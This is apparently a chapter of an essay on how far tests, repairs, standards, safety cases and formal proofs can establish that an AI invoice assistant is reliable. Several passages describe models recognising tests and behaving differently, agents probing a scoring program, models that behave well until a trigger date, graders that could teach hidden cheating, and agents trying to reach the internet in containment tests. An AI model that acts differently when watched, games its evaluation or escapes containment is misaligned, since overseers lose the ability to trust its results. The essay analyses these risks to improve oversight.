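### What a clean test can establish

Suppose the company runs the assistant on n emails, drawn at random from the kind it receives, and finds no errors. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so the bound is about 3/n.

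| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | At 1,000 emails a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | ten failures a day |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | one a day |
| 90,000 | 1 in 30,000 | one a month |
| 1.1 million | 1 in 365,000 | one a year |

To show that failures happen at most once in a given period, the company therefore needs three such periods' worth of email without a failure. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the company needs about 4,700 runs to support the same claim as 3,000 runs without a failure.

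Aviation met this problem much earlier. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a common requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. The figure is less extravagant than it looks, since it still leaves a probability of about 0.1 that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft will have such a failure in 30 years. They calculated what an observer who starts with no opinion about a program should believe after it has run for a time t₀ without failing. The probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is

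t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The program therefore has an even chance of running for as long again without failure. To establish an even chance that it will run for 10⁹ hours, someone would have to watch it run that long without failure, or about 114,000 years. By the same formula, an assistant that has handled 3,000 emails correctly has an even chance of failing within the next 3,000, and less than a 1% chance of getting through a year without failure.

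An observer can justify more confidence only by having some at the start. Littlewood and Strigini found the usual reasons for that initial confidence weak. One is the developer's record. If a method has produced n good systems out of n, an observer with no prior opinion should put the probability that the next is good at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 11/12 after ten successes. This estimate assumes that the next system resembles the previous ones, and nobody has a measure of similarity for software. Combining a good record with a long failure-free test helps, but not dramatically.

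Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns as well. In one command and control system, raising the estimated average time to the next failure from 289 to 1,054 units took nearly 12 times as much testing. Testing exposes the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the remaining faults rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

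The invoice company can run many copies of the assistant at once, but it soon runs out of suitable test emails. It receives 365,000 emails a year, and someone has to know the right answer for each one it uses. A model could write millions more, but the bound would then hold only for emails like the ones that model writes.

### Chosen inputs and recognised tests

The bound holds only if the test cases represent real use. Attackers break this condition because they look for the rare inputs that cause failures, and a million tests on ordinary email without a failure may not include any of those inputs.

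The other difficulty, which has no close parallel in aircraft software, is that a model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. Suppose it recognises 90% of the test emails and handles all of those correctly because it recognises them. Only 300 of 3,000 clean runs are then evidence about real use, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, or up to ten failures a day. If the model recognises every test, the runs provide no bound on failures in real use.

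In its September 2026 training guidelines, OpenAI advises developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block a run, according to The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines show that the company takes the risk seriously, but they do not show how common the behaviour is. The Hugging Face incident is more direct evidence that models attend to how people evaluate them, since METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked.

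Measuring test recognition is hard because a model can recognise a test without saying so. Developers look for signs in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The guidelines therefore bar the automated graders that score the model in training from seeing that text. A grader that penalised any mention of cheating could teach the model to cheat without mentioning it.

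The invoice company can avoid some of the problem by running the assistant on live email for a month while clerks process the same invoices and software discards the assistant's proposals. Nothing in the emails marks them as a test. However, a model that behaves well until a particular date or supplier appears could also pass this trial.

### Repairing a model

Suppose the assistant reads "1.250 euros" as one and a quarter euros. In an ordinary program, a programmer could trace the mistake to the line that converts text into numbers, correct it, and add a regression test, which checks from then on that "1.250" gives 1,250. Colleagues could read the change and see which other parts of the program use that line.

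A model has no such line. The parameters that affect how it reads the number also affect how it reads dates, names and threats of legal action. The developer can retrain it on more European invoices, but this changes the shared parameters, and nobody can tell what else has changed by inspecting them. The side effects can be serious. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat its predecessor on every injection test, yet Anthropic warned that it was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions.

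Ordinary patches also go wrong. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can reduce a program's reliability without limit, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be a long run without failures. A model with new parameters has to start that run again, because the 3,000 clean runs were evidence about the old ones. If the developer replaces the model every two months, the company can collect at most 60,000 clean runs from live email before the next change. The best bound it can reach is one failure in 20,000 emails, or one every 20 days.

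A regression test is also weaker for a model, because the same input can produce different outputs. If an attack worked one time in 100 on the old model, a single failed attempt on the new one is almost no evidence of a repair. The company would need about 300 failed attempts in a row to show that the rate had fallen below 1%.

For the invoice company, the best repair is often made outside the model. Ordinary code can extract the amount, apply the supplier's number format and compare the result with the purchase order. If that code has a fault, engineers can locate it, patch it and add a regression test.

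### Disclosure, pinning and re-approval

A researcher who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually tells the maker privately, waits for a patch, and then publishes the flaw with a list of affected versions. Customers can check whether their version is affected and install the patch.

Each step is harder for a model. The researcher may have one hostile email that works, and the developer may block that wording while other wordings still succeed. The list of affected versions may include models from several companies, since participants in the Gray Swan competition found strategies that worked against several model families. Publication then helps attackers while customers have no complete patch to install. Private disclosure still lets developers train against the attack and lets customers tighten the rules outside the model.

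Investigators also have to establish what kind of incident occurred. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents in the training and testing of agents. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. They count actions caused by prompt injection as instructed. If the invoice assistant proposes a fraudulent payment, the company therefore needs to know whether instructions in an email caused it. Rerunning the case may not show this. Participants at a NIST workshop in May warned that incidents are hard to reproduce because AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports.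 They recommended detailed records of the models, data and permissions in use, and contracts that specify when a supplier must report an incident.

Version pinning means keeping one fixed version in use so that earlier test results still apply. A company that runs a model on its own computers can pin it by keeping the file. A customer of an online service depends on the provider, and Yang's study of layered checks found that a service had answered some requests with an older model than the one requested. Pinning also delays security improvements. Makers of ordinary software can often add one fix to an old version without changing the rest, but a retrained model combines the fix with every other change.

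After any update, someone has to decide whether to let the new model replace the old one. OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models, and it must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. These reports are useful to customers but do not replace their own tests, because a change too small to be reported could still alter how the assistant reads a particular supplier's invoices.

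The company can reduce the work by separating the promises that depend on the monitor from those that depend on the model. When the model changes, the company must retest the promise that at most one invoice in 1,000 has the wrong amount. It does not need new approval for the promise that no payment goes to an account missing from the supplier records, because that promise depends on the monitor.

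### When "secure by design" is a fair description

A memory-safe language rules out a specific class of flaw, such as reading beyond the end of a list. The compiler and the checks it adds enforce this in every program, and programmers must mark any code that bypasses them, so the exceptions are visible. Google reported that memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024 as it moved new code to such languages. These languages do not prevent other mistakes, such as paying the wrong supplier.

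To make a comparable claim about an agent, developers must specify a class of failure that cannot occur, whatever the model outputs. Several designs meet this standard, each under different conditions.

| Design | What the model cannot cause | What has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor with a list of accounts | A payment to an account not on the list | The monitor, the list, and the absence of another route |
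| Plan fixed before reading, as in CaMeL | A tool call that the plan does not contain | The interpreter that runs the plan |
| Labels on data | A release of data that the labels forbid | The labels, the tracking software and the exceptions |
| Sandbox without a network connection | A direct message from the agent's code to the internet | The sandbox and its settings |

The last row has the weakest support, because most sandboxes rely on a large amount of software that nobody has verified. Training a model to resist injection, marking untrusted text, scanning for attacks, and asking a second model or a clerk to check only lower the rate of successful attacks. These measures are worth having, and for some promises they are all the company can get, but a vendor who calls them secure by design is using the phrase in a different sense from the one used here.

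Even a justified claim may cover little, so a buyer should ask which failures remain possible as well as which the design has removed.

### What the standards require in late 2026

CISA's Secure by Design campaign is voluntary. In May 2024 the agency added a pledge for software makers with seven goals, such as ending default passwords, publishing a vulnerability disclosure policy and measurably reducing at least one class of flaw within a year. The goal of reducing a class of flaw is hard to apply to a model, because developers can reduce the success rate of known attacks without removing the class.

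The ten practices that CISA published with NIST and the NSA in October 2026 are also voluntary, but they are more specific about agents. They include least privilege, single-use infrastructure, and network access limited to an approved list through a monitored gateway. They also include assessing the risks before a training run and starting only when the organisation's leaders are satisfied. Another is to design controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses, which is a sound response to the July incident.

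ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a finished European standard with 13 principles, which run from secure design to the disposal of data and models. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025 and gave national bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. The standard builds on guidelines from CISA and the UK's NCSC, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. An earlier version from April 2025 also had 13 principles, divided into 72 items that an organisation can track, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. ETSI also publishes guidance on assessing whether a system conforms.

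The standard's principles include evaluating threats, enabling human responsibility, testing, regular updates and monitoring the system's behaviour. A company that did none of these would be reckless, so the standard is a useful minimum. But when the component is a model, the principles on testing and security updates conflict, because each update invalidates the evidence from earlier tests.

NIST is further behind. Its Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls, and an overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular kind of system. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the agency plans overlays for five uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. NIST replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in the project's name on 20 October 2026. It had aimed to issue a first draft for public comment early in the 2026 fiscal year,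 which began in October 2025. By early December 2026 it had published a concept paper, dated August 2025, and an annotated outline for predictive AI, dated January 2026, but no overlay for agents that organisations could comply with.

### Safety cases

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A checklist, by comparison, records only whether an organisation has carried out certain tasks. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* proposed them in 2024 for both self-regulation and government regulation of AI.

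A safety case for the invoice assistant might start from the claim that fraud will cost the company less than €10,000 a year. It would divide this into smaller claims, for example that no money goes to unlisted accounts and that listed suppliers rarely get paid for false invoices. The monitor's code, the network tests and the procedure for changing supplier records would support the first claim. Trials and the daily payment cap would support the second. A critic could then see which claim rests on a guarantee and which on 3,000 clean runs. Real safety cases are much longer. In sketches of such arguments for its own models, Anthropic expects that a full one could run to hundreds of pages and would ideally bound the probability of catastrophe.

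On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for developers to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI would like this documentation to meet the standard of a safety case, but calls that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee. In August, it had acted on a similar principle by holding back its largest planned run while it gathered evidence of alignment from smaller ones, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports.

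The proposed process is stricter than an ordinary internal review. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the steps. The training team argues that alignment training, containment and monitoring make a training run safe enough. A colleague from outside the team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, which the team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. If staff discover something that undermines the argument, such as a new flaw in a sandbox, every affected run is paused under a plan prepared in advance.

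The veto and the dissent report are the most valuable parts, because the people who want a run to continue would otherwise write and judge the argument themselves. Still, everyone with a veto works for the company, which loses money when training stops. Auditors are supposed to get enough access to check the argument, and their value will depend on whether they can publish their disagreements.

A safety case also cannot be stronger than its evidence. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 1993 that developers combined different kinds of evidence informally and often unconvincingly, and a long safety case can have the same flaw. For example, OpenAI's inference from small runs to a large one holds if the large model resembles the small ones, but OpenAI's own remark about new complexity is a reason to doubt that it does.

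By November, OpenAI had added safety cases to its procedures. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also requires a safety review before a model advances from research to internal use and then to release. Part of the evidence comes from tests in which teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. On 1 December the Greek site InfoCom reported that OpenAI had proposed that all developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models cross agreed capability thresholds. OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce this. It suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but the perplexity values OpenAI has published come from internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

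### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want more than an argument from tests. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, among them Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a family of methods that would give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. Each method has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world;
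- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, in a form that others can check.

The driverless vehicle with a braking controller is a small example of this approach. The equations of motion are the world model, "never hit the obstacle" is the specification, and the short proof about stopping distances fills the verifier's role. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to extend the approach to far more general systems. They allow guarantees that bound the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out, and they expect AI to help build the models and proofs.

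Andrew Dickson replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs concern symbols, and that the threats people most want to exclude depend on parts of the world nobody can model accurately enough. One of his examples is that nobody can calculate from first principles what a new DNA sequence would do in a human body. Anthropic, writing separately about safety cases, also considers a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety probably infeasible. Littlewood and Strigini had already pointed out that a proof about ordinary software covers a formal description of the product and its environment, and that this description may be wrong.

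Let ε be the proved bound on the probability of harm if the world model is right, and δ the probability that the model is wrong in some way that matters. The total probability of harm is at most ε + δ. If ε is one in a billion and δ is 1%, the bound is about 1%, and a better proof would not lower it noticeably. The estimate of δ has to come from observation and judgement, so the limits on testing apply to it too.

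Defenders of the proposal can answer that a world model need not be accurate to be useful. If the model is deliberately pessimistic, the guarantee can hold despite many errors in it. This works where someone knows which assumptions are pessimistic, as when engineers assume that a vehicle has weak brakes and needs a longer distance to stop. For an agent that writes to thousands of people, it is unclear what the pessimistic assumption would be, short of assuming that any message could do harm and forbidding them all.

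Progress since 2024 has mostly improved the verifier, because models can now write much of the proof, and has done less for the world model and the specification. The proposal therefore looks most promising for systems such as vehicles, power grids and payment monitors, whose designers already have good equations or exact rules. For the invoice assistant, a proof could cover where the money goes, but proving that an invoice is genuine would require a world model that includes the supplier's honesty.
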